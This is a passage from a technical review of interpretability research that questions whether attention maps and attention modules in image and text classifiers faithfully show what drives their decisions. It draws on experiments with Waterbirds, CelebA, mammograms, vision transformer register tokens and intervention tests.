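To test whether the mask score responds to a known bias, Serianni and colleagues built versions of Waterbirds in which between 50 and 100 percent of the training birds had the matching background. At 50 percent, the background carries no information about the label. They trained 20 ResNet-18 networks for each setting and tested them on images in which every bird was equally likely to have either background. From the least to the most biased setting, the mask score for the bird fell from 0.72 to 0.42 and worst-group accuracy from 0.81 to 0.21. Ten EfficientNetV2-S networks per setting showed a very similar pattern.

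This is good evidence that the maps move off the bird when the training data push a classifier towards the background. The cause is known, and with 20 networks per setting a lucky training run cannot explain the result. The mask score fell by 42 percent of its initial value and worst-group accuracy by 74 percent, which contradicts Serianni and colleagues' claim that the fall in mask score "almost exactly mirrors the proportional decrease" in worst-group accuracy.

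A flat map scores 0.42 for an object that covers about 15 percent of the image. If the birds are roughly that size, the maps of the most biased networks were no better than flat, and if the birds are larger, they were worse. The experiment also compares averages across training settings, but an auditor with a single classifier and a mask score of 0.55 has no such series to compare it with.

A low score does not identify the fault either. Serianni and colleagues distinguish between a classifier that uses the whole background, one that uses a ship, and one that uses only part of the bird, such as a wing in flight. All three would have a lower mask score, although the last one uses the right object.

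### Faces

On the portraits in CelebA, however, Serianni and colleagues found no strong correlation across attributes between the mask score and worst-group accuracy. They trained ResNet-50 networks to predict facial attributes and, for 17 attributes, compared the networks' maps with masks of the corresponding parts of the face. They defined the groups by combining each attribute with the label "male".

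Lipstick had a fairly high worst-group accuracy but a low mask score. Serianni and colleagues suggest that the networks focus on features linked to gender instead of the mouth. The mouth's small size could explain some of the low score, since a flat map scores only 0.11 for a region that covers 3 percent of the image. The heatmap score is better evidence for their reading because it doesn't use a mask. For lipstick and "male" it was 0.94, the highest of any attribute. The lowest, for black hair, was still 0.63, so maps of two facial attributes overlap a good deal even when the attributes are barely related.

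The eyeglasses label shows how a high Attention-IoU score can be misleading. The predicted label correlated only weakly with "male" (0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement), yet the heatmap score was 0.86. Serianni and colleagues suspected that the networks used different cues in the same place, which Attention-IoU cannot tell apart. So they trained new networks to predict "male" using only pictures of people with glasses, and the maps moved from the eyes to the mouth. If both labels had depended on the same feature, the maps should have stayed where they were. This evidence is indirect because it comes from new networks, but it is convincing enough to treat 0.86 as a false alarm.

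An average can also hide differences between groups of images. The score comparing the "mustache" and "male" heatmaps was 0.94 for people labelled not male and between 0.82 and 0.84 for people labelled male. Apparently the networks rule out a mustache largely from signs of gender, and use more detail from the face when those signs indicate a man.

Blond and wavy hair had similar correlations with "male" in the networks' predicted labels (0.34 and 0.37), but blond hair had the higher heatmap score (0.72 against 0.65). Serianni and colleagues then changed the training set so that the correlation with "male" varied between −0.5 and −0.1. The score for wavy hair followed the correlation closely, while the score for blond hair did not change. They infer that an unlabelled confounder, which they do not identify, links blond hair to gender. Rebalancing the labels might therefore help with wavy hair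 but do little for blond hair.

### Mammograms with and without attention modules

None of these experiments involved an added attention module. *Investigating the Impact of Attention on Mammogram Classification* (Berghouse, Bebis and Tavakkoli, 2023) compared networks with and without SE, ECA and CBAM on classifying abnormalities in mammograms as benign or malignant. Berghouse and colleagues added each module to three standard networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-169 and RegNetX-64) and trained them at two image resolutions, separately for masses and for calcifications (small calcium deposits), which gives twelve comparisons per module.

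They computed attribution maps with LayerCAM, a method related to Grad-CAM that weights each position separately, and measured the maps' IoU with the annotated abnormality. The last column below gives the chance of a result at least as far from six, in the same direction, as the one observed if every comparison were a coin toss.

| Module | Overlap rose in | Chance under coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
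| ECA | 9 of 12 | 7% |
| SE | 7 of 12 | 39% |
| CBAM | 2 of 12 | 2% |

Overlap rose in 18 of 36 comparisons. The comparisons share networks and images, so the percentages are only a rough guide, but CBAM had the most lopsided result, with few increases. It is also the only one of the three modules with a spatial step, and its designers claimed that it makes a network focus on the target object. Berghouse and colleagues report the counts without the underlying values, so ECA's nine increases may have been large or trivial.

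They nevertheless conclude that "attention improves focus on task-relevant regions for mammogram classification". They base this on a positive correlation between IoU and AU-ROC across the trained models. AU-ROC is the probability that a classifier gives a random malignant image a higher score than a random benign one. The correlation was stronger for models with attention than for those without, and strongest for ECA.

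A module can strengthen the correlation between overlap and AU-ROC without increasing the overlap. Suppose three networks with a module have overlaps of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and AU-ROC values of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80. The correlation is perfect, but if the same networks without the module all had an overlap of 0.4, the module lowered the overlap in every network. Something like this seems to have happened with CBAM, which had a stronger correlation than the plain networks but a higher overlap in only two comparisons.

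Differences in difficulty between conditions could also explain the correlation. IoU and classification scores were both higher at the higher resolution, and both were higher for masses than for calcifications. Pooling easy and hard conditions in one scatter plot would produce a correlation even if a network's focus had no effect on its accuracy. Berghouse and colleagues could not explain why the correlation was stronger at high resolution when the modules improved classification more at low resolution.

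Their choice of threshold makes the IoU values less reliable. They searched for the threshold that gave the highest IoU, which requires the same masks that the maps are scored against. The search treats all networks alike, so it doesn't obviously favour the modules. But it can give a perfect score to a map whose values are barely higher on the lesion than elsewhere, as the almost flat map in the four-cell example shows. Fixing the threshold in advance on separate images would have avoided this problem.

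ECA may well improve overlap on mammograms a little. SE seems equally likely to raise or lower it, and the evidence suggests that CBAM lowers it.

### Positions in the map and places in the image

The assumption that a position in the feature map corresponds to the same place in the image is only roughly true of a convolutional network. The ResNet-18 in the Waterbirds experiment reduces a 224 × 224 pixel photograph to a 7 × 7 grid, so each cell corresponds to a 32 × 32 pixel square. A bird's head and the lake beside it can easily share a cell.

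The patch of the image that can influence a cell, its receptive field, grows with every layer $l$ according to

$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (w_l - 1)\,d_{l-1}$$

where $w_l$ is the width of the filter and $d_{l-1}$ the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions in the layer below. For the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 this gives a patch 196 pixels wide, which for a central position is 77 percent of the photograph. For ResNet-18 it gives 435 pixels, almost twice the width of the image. Pixels near the centre of the patch usually count for much more than those at its edge, because they reach the position through many more paths. That is why the maps in the Waterbirds experiment could respond to the background at all. Still, nothing in the architecture prevents a cell over the bird from carrying information about the lake.

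Channel attention lets distant parts of the image affect a value more directly. An SE block computes its weights from all positions, so every value after it depends on the entire image. In the worked example with the bird and water channels, CBAM's channel step reduced the value at the bird's head from 4 to 2.92. If only the water is removed, the same formulas give 3.97, about a third higher.

### Background tokens that describe the whole image

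Vision transformers represent each image patch as a vector, called a token, and mix information across positions in every layer. Most also add a class token, which belongs to no patch and collects information for the final output. The usual attention map shows how much weight the class token gives to each patch in the last layer, averaged over the heads.

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) reports that these maps often have bright spots in empty parts of the background. It traces the spots to a small group of tokens whose norm (vector length) is about ten times the usual value. In the largest version of DINOv2, a transformer that Meta trained without labels, 2.37 percent of tokens were in this group. These tokens occurred mainly where a patch closely resembled its neighbours, as in a uniform background.

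To find out what these tokens contain, Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models on single tokens. The models correctly predicted a token's position in the image for 41.7 percent of ordinary tokens but only 22.8 percent of high-norm ones. However, they identified the object in the image more accurately from a high-norm token than from an ordinary one, with 69.0 percent accuracy against 65.8 on ImageNet and 84.9 percent against 18.6 on the 200 bird species of CUB. The token for a background patch could thus be enough to identify the bird, because the network had overwritten the patch's own content with a description of the whole image.

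A bright spot on the lake may reflect information about the duck. The overlap score would still be low, and the auditor would suspect a spurious cue, perhaps wrongly.

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found how these tokens arise. In OpenCLIP, a model trained on images with captions, fewer than ten neurons in one layer were consistently highly active at the affected positions. By editing a small set of such neurons, Jiang and colleagues could move the high norms to any patch, and the peaks of the attention map moved with them. When they moved the high norms to an extra token outside the image, the map became clean and zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3 percent. Switching the neurons off instead lowered accuracy by about 20 percent. So the network needs this store of information, but its location is close to arbitrary. A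 better overlap score after such an edit would therefore not mean that the network had begun to rely more on the object.

How common high-norm tokens are depends on the architecture. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the main results for the largest DINOv2 and also found high-norm tokens in smaller models. Darcet and colleagues had emphasized model size more. The table gives the ImageNet accuracy of a linear classifier that receives a single token.

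| Model | Ordinary token (%) | High-norm token (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, largest | 50.0 | 68.3 |
| OpenCLIP, base | 59.2 | 69.5 |
| DeiT3, medium | 69.2 | 79.0 |
| DINOv2, small | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| Swin, small | 74.1 | 76.2 |
| PVT-b2 | 69.3 | 63.5 |

The pattern is weak or reversed in Swin and PVT, which process the image at several resolutions. The small DINOv2 has no distinct group of high-norm tokens, and the difference there is correspondingly slight. Baxevanakis and colleagues also found bright spots in attention maps at tokens with an ordinary norm, for example in the large DINOv2, so checking the norms is not enough to rule out such spots in a map.

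In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) decomposed the tokens of a small DINOv2 into features and found that the high-norm tokens mostly encoded texture and background. Removing these tokens' five most active features changed the later patch representations by only 0.31 percent, which seems to contradict the idea that the tokens matter to the network. But the team selected the top 2.37 percent of tokens by norm in a model that, according to Baxevanakis and colleagues, has no real outliers. They probably studied ordinary tokens at the upper end of the range, so their result is weak evidence about the large models.

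### Cleaner maps that explain less

Darcet and colleagues trained transformers with a few additional tokens, called registers, that correspond to no patch and give the network somewhere else to store global information. The high-norm patches disappeared and the maps became smooth. On one benchmark, a method that finds objects from the network's features located 55.4 percent of them correctly with DINOv2, up from 35.3 percent without registers. With OpenCLIP, the figure fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1 percent.

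*ViT-5* (2026), a proposal for an updated vision transformer, includes four registers by default on the grounds that they help the class token attend "more accurately to semantically meaningful regions of the image". Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, give a reason to doubt this for large models. With registers, the attention output of the class token is

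$$o = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{patches}} a_i v_i \;+ \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{registers}} a_j v_j$$

where $a$ is an attention weight and $v$ the value vector of a token. A map can display only the first sum, since registers have no place in the image. Suppose the registers receive 80 percent of the attention and the bird receives 14 of the remaining 20. Rescaled for display, the map puts 70 percent of its mass on the bird and would get a high overlap score, although most of the output comes from elsewhere.

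Lappe and Giese tested how well attention to the patches accounts for the output of DINOv2 with registers, using four model sizes. They forced the class token in the last layer to attend either to the patches alone or to the registers alone, and compared each result with the normal output. In the two smaller models, with 21 and 86 million parameters, the patches alone reproduced the normal output almost perfectly. In the models with 300 million and 1.1 billion parameters, the patch-based output matched poorly, and in the largest model the registers alone came closer to the normal output than the patches alone did. For one image with a tidy attention map, the patch-based output had a cosine similarity of −0.0092 with the normal output, so the two were practically unrelated, though they note that not every image is so extreme.

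Removing the registers doesn't solve the problem. In the largest DINOv2 without them, most of the class token's final value came through the skip connection, which copies its state from the previous layer past the attention step. The last layer's attention weights therefore describe only a small correction to a nearly finished output. This makes overlap scores for last-layer attention easier to defend in small transformers than in large ones.

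*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2026) reports a similar mismatch using a test that doesn't involve attention weights. The researchers scored each patch by the similarity between its final vector and the vector for the whole image. Then, in a version of the pointing game, they checked whether the highest-scoring patch lay inside the box around the object. On ImageNet, it did for 68.4 percent of images with a ResNet, 42.7 percent with a vision transformer, and 41.5 percent with a transformer with registers. A random point would succeed at a rate equal to the boxes' average share of the image area. Since ImageNet objects often fill much of the frame, the transformers may have been close to chance.

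When Shi and colleagues then hid up to 70 percent of the input image's patches, starting with the highest-scoring ones, the transformer's accuracy did not fall and sometimes rose slightly. Hiding the lowest-scoring patches instead reduced accuracy by up to 60 percent. An auditor who treated the map's peaks as the evidence would have picked almost exactly the wrong patches. Information about the object had probably spread into the background tokens, which then resembled the global output without contributing evidence of their own.

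Restricting that spread brings the map closer to the object but lowers accuracy. When Shi and colleagues limited attention to small windows in every layer of a smaller transformer, the pointing score rose from 50.1 to 59.8 percent, but accuracy on ImageNet fell from 72.3 to 63.9 percent. Limiting it in only four layers raised the pointing score by 2.0 points and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points.

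## Testing whether attention weights change the decision

A map of attention weights is faithful if it shows what the classifier's decision depends on. Overlap scores cannot establish faithfulness, because a module's weights can peak on the bird even when later layers cancel their effect or do not use them. A more direct check is to change only the attention weights in a trained network and measure how the output changes.

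### What a sigmoid gate does

The sigmoid weights of SE, ECA, CBAM and SimAM are always below 1, so multiplying by them can only shrink a value. When a paper describes a channel or position as emphasised, the module has shrunk it less than the others. *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* uses the more accurate term "recalibration".

*Keep It SimPool* (2023), a study of pooling methods, notes that SE's channel weights are also "not mutually exclusive", so a module can give every channel a weight of 0.9 or every channel 0.1. An auditor can therefore learn little from a weight of 0.9 without knowing the other weights and what the next layers do with them.

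### Bypassing, permuting and averaging

Suppose an image shows a landbird beside a lake. Its feature map has only two values, 4 for the bird's plumage and 3 for the water. The classification margin (the landbird score minus the waterbird score) is the plumage value minus the water value. The attention module gives the plumage a weight of 0.9 and the water 0.5.

| Intervention | Weights | Values after the module | Margin |
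|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9, 0.5 | 3.6, 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Bypass the module | 1, 1 | 4, 3 | 1.0 |
| Permute the weights | 0.5, 0.9 | 2.0, 2.7 | −0.7 |
| Use their average | 0.7, 0.7 | 2.8, 2.1 | 0.7 |

Only the permutation changes the prediction, but the module more than doubles the margin compared with the bypass. An auditor who only counts changed predictions would miss this effect, so it is better to record the margin or the class probabilities.

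Bypassing the module removes both the extra weight it gives the plumage and the general shrinkage. Averaging the weights within the image removes only the extra weight, so it is a cleaner test of selection. Permuting keeps the same set of weights but assigns them to the wrong features. With spatial attention, this turns a smooth map into a patchwork unlike anything the network was trained on, and the output may change for that reason alone. Using the weights that the module computed for another photograph reduces this problem.

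An auditor can also replace each channel's weight with its average over many images. This keeps any fixed preference for certain channels and removes only the module's adjustments to each image.

### Weights that hardly vary between images

Channel attention may adapt so little to individual images that there is little adaptation to remove. In *Stripe Observation Guided Inference Cost-free Attention Mechanism*, Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) examined the SE blocks of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and found that each channel received almost the same weight for every image. The standard deviation across images was close to zero for most channels, and most weights had nearly settled after 30 epochs of training.

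A channel weight that is the same for every image is equivalent to a different convolution filter. With filter $K$, bias $b$ and a constant weight $v$,

$$(x * K + b)\,v = x * (vK) + vb$$

so the weight can disappear into the filter without any change in the output. Huang and colleagues used this to build networks whose attention modules received a learned vector during training instead of the image's channel averages. The weights were then constant by design, and the researchers merged them into the neighbouring layers afterwards. ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.13 percent to 76.70 with the SE version and 76.87 with the ECA version, although the finished networks contained no attention module.

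A plain ResNet-50 could have represented the same function, so the gain must come from how the extra parameters affected training, not from focusing on the right part of a particular photograph. This doesn't prove that an ordinary SE block works the same way. Huang and colleagues did not replace the attention weights in a trained SE network with their averages, and the small variation around those averages could matter to later layers. The result also doesn't show how much spatial attention varies.

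Bypassing an attention module could change many predictions even if its weights barely vary between images, because the later layers were trained on features scaled by those weights. Replacing each channel's weight with its average over images would then change almost no predictions. An auditor who ran only the bypass test might conclude that the module selects evidence in each image, when it applies nearly the same scaling to all of them.

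### "Attention is not Explanation"

A dispute about such interventions began in research on language. The networks studied there turn each word $t$ of a text into a vector $h_t$, compute softmax weights $\alpha_t$, and pass the weighted average $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$ to the output layer. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if the weights explained a prediction, words with high weights should also be important by other measures, and very different weights should produce a different prediction.

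They first compared the weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much deleting a word changes the output. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Most of their networks used a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the text in both directions, so each word's vector can contain information about all the others. The average agreement with gradients was between 0.08 and 0.47 on the classification tasks. With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, it was between 0.65 and 0.81.

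Jain and Wallace then shuffled the weights for each text 100 times. In one negative film review, the largest weight was on the word "waste", but shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while barely changing the output. For the same review, they found weights that were largest on "was", and the output remained 0.01. Records of patients with diabetes were an exception. A few words in them were strong evidence for the diagnosis, and moving the weights did change the prediction.

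### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison with gradients convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. A trained part of the network computes the weights, and the other layers learned to work with it. Jain and Wallace detached the weights and adjusted them separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained network would produce the alternatives.

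The search also had a lot of freedom because an average film review in the data has 179 words. Its 179 weights combine into a single output, and many combinations of weights give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that the original weights could still be an explanation without being the only one.

"Attention is not not Explanation" first proposes a simple check, which is to train the same network with all attention weights fixed at the same value. On two news datasets, this lowered F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, by less than 0.01. The paper dropped both datasets because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

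For the remaining datasets they trained a complete second network to imitate the first one's predictions $\hat y_b$ while moving its attention weights $\alpha_b$ as far away as possible. The loss for the second network, with predictions $\hat y_a$ and weights $\alpha_a$, was

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where TVD measures the difference in predictions, KL the difference in weights, and $\lambda$ how strongly training favours different weights. The last column below shows how far the weights moved, on a scale whose maximum is about 0.69.

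| Task | F1, original | F1, equal weights | F1, imitator | Distance of imitator's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.41 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.48 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.41 |
| Single sentences (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.51 |

When training did not reward different weights ($\lambda = 0$), the distance was only 0.04 to 0.10. The alternative weights meet Wiegreffe and Pinter's own objection, because a trained network produced them and kept its accuracy. They acknowledge that the weights can be manipulated, but add that the original search made this look much easier than it is. For image classifiers, the experiment is a reason to be cautious about premise 6, the assumption that nobody has altered the map separately from the decision.

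Their best evidence in favour of attention came from a small network that received each word in isolation, with attention weights supplied from outside. On film reviews, its F1 was 0.905 with the original network's weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with an imitator's weights. The original weights had evidently picked out useful words, but this does not establish that the original network depended on those words. An LSTM can store evidence from "waste" in the vector for "was", and the weights of a network that relies on that vector would be a poor guide to isolated words even if they governed its own decision.

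The dispute is largely about what an explanation is for. Wiegreffe and Pinter separate plausible explanations, which make sense to a person, from faithful ones. An auditor needs faithful explanations, and Wiegreffe and Pinter's results leave Jain and Wallace's doubts about faithfulness mostly unresolved. Brauwers and Frasincar also advise extreme care in drawing conclusions from attention weights.

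More recent work on language models supports that caution. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied instructions not to use a word that the model was very likely to use. The share of attention on the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.011 when the model failed to comply and 0.012 when it complied. The paper treats attention as a signal about where information flows, which leaves open whether the network uses that information.

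### What carries over to image modules

A position in a late convolutional layer depends on a large patch of the photograph, much as a word's vector in an LSTM depends on the neighbouring words. The better results for the word-by-word encoder therefore give little reason to trust attention weights plotted over a 7 × 7 grid. Jain and Wallace place convolutional networks somewhere between their two encoders.

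Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to free-floating weights also applies here, and it is stronger for channel attention. The last stage of a ResNet-18 has 512 channels. If only average pooling and a linear layer for 100 classes follow the module, keeping all class scores fixed imposes 100 equations on the 512 channel weights. The weights can therefore change slightly in at least 412 independent directions without changing any class score. Such alternative weights exist whether or not the module selects good evidence, so finding them is not a useful test.

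Residual networks complicate interventions further. In the text classifiers, every word's vector passed through the weighted average, so a weight of zero removed it. A ResNet block, however, has a shortcut that carries its input past the attention module. Setting the lake's weight to zero in one block leaves the lake's features in the shortcut, and the next block can still use them. An auditor who bypasses one of the sixteen CBAM modules in a ResNet-50 also learns little about the other fifteen.

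For image classifiers, a close equivalent to training a second network with equal weights is training the classifier without the module or with a fixed rule in its place. Wang and colleagues used a rule with no learned parameters and obtained about half of SE's gain. Retraining shows whether the task benefits from learned weights, but testing whether an existing network relies on the weights it computes requires intervening on that network.

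Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Spatial Attention Mechanisms in Deep Networks*, took attention apart in more detail, using object detection, semantic segmentation (assigning a class to every pixel) and translation. In the version of self-attention they studied, the weight that position $q$ gives to position $k$ is proportional to

$$\exp(\mathcal E_1 + \mathcal E_2 + \mathcal E_3 + \mathcal E_4)$$

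The first term compares the contents of the two positions. The second depends on the content of $q$ and the distance between the positions, the third on the content of $k$ alone, and the fourth on the distance alone. Zhu and colleagues removed terms and found that comparing contents mattered very little in self-attention, although it was vital for matching words between the two languages in translation. The usual reading of a self-attention map, that a patch attends to related patches, therefore describes a term that contributed little to accuracy on these image tasks. They measured final performance, which shows what the tasks need but not how the model made any single prediction.

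### Whether a highly weighted part supports the prediction

Even a weight that strongly affects the output can mislead, because the feature it applies to may count against the predicted class. Suppose the module in the landbird example had given the water a weight of 0.95. The map would show the water as the most important feature, and a reader might think the water led to the landbird prediction, when it was the strongest evidence for the other class.

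Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, designed a test for this. It takes the part $x^*$ of the input with the largest explanation weight in absolute value, $w(x^*)$, removes it, and measures the drop in the network's confidence in its original prediction $\hat y$:

$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat y} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat y}$$

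If $w(x^*)$ and $\Delta C$ have opposite signs, the explanation fails for that input. Attention weights are never negative, so they fail the test whenever confidence rises after the removal. Liu and colleagues applied the test to text classifiers and to networks that answer questions about photographs. The table gives the percentage of failures. In the table, $\nabla\alpha$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the attention weight.

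| Explanation | Yelp reviews | AG News | Questions about photographs (VQA 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ (attention weight alone) | 31 | 28 | 40 |
| $\alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla\alpha)$ | 16 | 18 | 27 |
| $\alpha \cdot \lvert\nabla\alpha\rvert$ | 15 | 7 | 25 |
| $\alpha \cdot \nabla\alpha$ | 2 | 3 | 6 |

On photographs, attention weights fail 40 percent of the time, which is not much better than the 50 percent expected if the sign of each effect were random. Liu and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to the missing sign, but the third row suggests that this is only part of it. The values in that row are also never negative, yet they fail about as rarely as the signed values in the second row, and much more rarely on news. They probably do better because they take the size of the gradient into account, which favors parts of the input with larger effects.

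Some of the failures may be trivial. The test counts any rise in confidence, however small, and a region with almost no effect can fall on either side of zero. The success of $\alpha \cdot \nabla\alpha$ is also partly built in. One of the three ways in which Liu and colleagues removed a part was to set its attention weight to zero, and the first-order estimate of that change is

$$f(\alpha_i) - f(0) \approx \alpha_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial \alpha_i}$$

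which is the explanation itself. The other two methods deleted or blanked the input and raise the problems common to all interventions on the image. Averaging the three makes the result more credible than zeroing the weight alone would have.

The same product is easy to compute for a sigmoid gate. In the first example, the margin's gradient is 4 with respect to the plumage's weight and −3 with respect to the water's weight. Multiplying these gradients by the weights, 0.9 and 0.5, gives 3.6 and −1.5. The signs correctly show that the plumage supports the landbird prediction and the water opposes it. A map of the weights alone would not show this difference, because both weights are positive.

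### A stable map in speech

An attention map can be reproducible without being faithful. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (Won, 2026) studied a speech system that detects fake voices. The system's attention map shows how much weight it gives to each of thirteen layers of a speech encoder. When Won recomputed the average map on 200 random resamples of the recordings, the maps had an average rank correlation of 0.99.

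Won then removed the layers from the attention path one at a time and measured how much the error rate rose. For replayed recordings, the error rate tended to rise more when the removed layer had more attention (rank correlation 0.62, $p = 0.03$). Won found no evidence of this link for synthetic speech (−0.28, $p = 0.35$). The exact correlations are uncertain because they come from thirteen layers of one trained model, but they are enough to show that stability under resampling is a poor substitute for an intervention. An image module that passes on one task would also need a new test on another.

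### The first-order change in margin

Puhan and Priya (2026), in *Understanding the Effect of Visual Attention in CNNs*, applied a bypass test to image modules and derived a formula to predict its result. Let $F$ be the feature map before the module, written as one long vector, and $W$ the weights that the module applies to it. The module changes the features by

$$\delta F = W\odot F - F = (W - 1)\odot F$$

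where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The margin is $M = z_y - z_c$, with $z_y$ for the score of the correct class and $z_c$ for the score of its strongest competitor when the network runs without the module. The actual effect of the module is

$$\Delta M = M(F + \delta F) - M(F)$$

The layers after the module consist mostly of linear operations and ReLUs. As long as no ReLU switches between passing its input and returning zero, the margin is a linear function of $F$. Its slope in each direction is then the gradient $d = \nabla_F M$, and the predicted change is

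$$\widehat{\Delta M} = d^{T}\delta F = \sum_i d_i\,(W_i - 1)\,F_i$$

The Decision Alignment Score (DAS) is the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the change in the features:

$$\Psi = \frac{d^{T}\delta F}{\lVert d\rVert\,\lVert\delta F\rVert}$$

It is 1 if the module moves the features in the direction that raises the margin fastest, −1 if it moves them in the opposite direction, and 0 if the movement doesn't change the margin to first order.

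For the landbird, $F = (4, 3)$, $W = (0.9, 0.5)$ and $d = (1, -1)$. The module changes the features by $(-0.4, -1.5)$, so the predicted change in margin is $-0.4 + 1.5 = 1.1$. This matches the actual change from 1.0 to 2.1. The lengths of $d$ and the feature change are 1.41 and 1.55, which gives a DAS of about 0.50.

The entire gain comes from the water. Because $W_i - 1$ is always negative for a sigmoid gate, a feature can raise the margin relative to a bypass only if it counts against the correct class. The plumage, which the module supposedly emphasised, contributes −0.4. If the reference is instead the average weight of 0.7, the plumage contributes $(0.9 - 0.7)\cdot 4 = 0.8$ and the water 0.6. Whether emphasis on the bird helped the decision therefore depends on the reference point.

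The formula becomes inaccurate when a ReLU switches on or off. Suppose the margin were the plumage value minus $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{water} - 2)$. Without the module, it would be $4 - 2 = 2$. With the module, the water value falls to 1.5, the ReLU returns zero, and the margin is 3.6. The gradient at the starting point is $(1, -2)$, so the formula predicts a rise of 2.6, but the actual rise is 1.6.

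### Results on CIFAR-100

Puhan and Priya tested SimAM and CBAM on CIFAR-100 (60,000 images in 100 classes) with five convolutional networks. In one set of experiments, every block had a module, and they bypassed only the last module. Across the ten combinations of module and network, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in margin ranged from 0.90 to 1.00, and it was at least 0.99 in seven of them. The correlation between DAS and the actual change ranged from 0.87 to 0.98.

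They also trained versions of ResNet-18 with a single module in one of the network's four stages. The formula worked for modules in the late stages but failed for those in the early stages.

| Module and stage | Predicted and actual change, correlation | DAS and actual change, correlation | Mean absolute error of prediction | ReLUs that switched (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimAM, stage 1 | −0.16 | −0.14 | 21.67 | 35.8 |
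| SimAM, stage 2 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 7.45 | 28.7 |
| SimAM, stage 3 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 5.9 |
| SimAM, stage 4 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 7.9 |
| CBAM, stage 1 | −0.04 | −0.03 | 11.16 | 29.7 |
| CBAM, stage 2 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 14.39 | 31.1 |
| CBAM, stage 3 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 5.32 | 20.5 |
| CBAM, stage 4 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 8.0 |

An error of 21.67 makes the prediction useless, since a margin of 5 already makes the correct class about 150 times as probable as its competitor. The formula failed in this way for the network with SimAM in the first stage, the module that seemed to help most. That network had the highest accuracy of all the ResNet-18 versions, at 77.99 percent, compared with 76.88 percent without attention.

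The near-perfect agreement for final modules is not very impressive, because a linear approximation has little opportunity to fail when so few operations follow the module. In ResNet-18, the last module is followed only by batch normalisation, the addition of the shortcut, one ReLU, average pooling and a linear layer. The three lowest correlations for final modules come from ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, where more layers follow the module.

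Close agreement also doesn't mean that the module selects anything useful. The averaged weights in the landbird example (0.7 for both features) favor neither feature, yet the formula exactly predicts the change of −0.3 they cause in the margin, from 1.0 to 0.7. The correlation with DAS adds little, because DAS is the predicted change divided by the lengths of two vectors, so it should correlate strongly with the actual change whenever the prediction is accurate.

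CBAM had a predictable effect on ResNet-18 but did not improve its accuracy. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 1.00, but accuracy was 76.19 percent with CBAM in every block and 76.88 percent without it. All four versions with a single CBAM module were also below the baseline, by 0.15 to 0.43 points. These gaps are small, since each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.4 points with 10,000 test images, and Puhan and Priya do not report the spread across training runs. CBAM improved accuracy on the other four networks.

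### What the bypass can misrepresent

The bypass puts the network in a state it was not trained for. Puhan and Priya placed each module directly before batch normalisation, which subtracts a channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation, using values stored during training. Suppose a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and a module multiplies it by 0.5 for every image. The stored mean is then 1 and the stored standard deviation 0.5. An activation of 3 becomes 1.5 after the module and $(1.5 - 1)/0.5 = 1$ after normalisation. Without the module, and with the matching stored values of 2 and 1, it would also become $(3 - 2)/1 = 1$, so the module has no effect.

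If the auditor bypasses the module but keeps the stored mean and standard deviation, the result is $(3 - 1)/0.5 = 4$, so the test shows a large effect even though the module does nothing. SimAM's weights are typically around 0.68, so bypassing it enlarges the activations by roughly half. When the bypass is in an early stage, every later block receives the distorted values, which may explain part of the very large errors in the first two stages. Recomputing the stored means and standard deviations with the module bypassed would remove this particular distortion. Replacing the weights with their average would also keep the activations closer to those the network was trained on.

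The evidence also comes from only one dataset, with images of 32 × 32 pixels, on which a module has far less background to suppress than in an ordinary photograph. A positive change in margin does not mean that the module emphasises the right evidence, because attention to the water also helps a classifier recognise a duck on a lake.

An auditor could test for this by running a version of the experiment on Waterbirds and computing the average change in margin separately for each combination of bird and background. If the module raised the margin for waterbirds on water and lowered it for waterbirds on land, its weights would be strengthening the spurious cue, even if the average change over all test images were positive. Puhan and Priya did not make this comparison, and CIFAR-100 lacks the background labels it requires.

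## Checking channel attention

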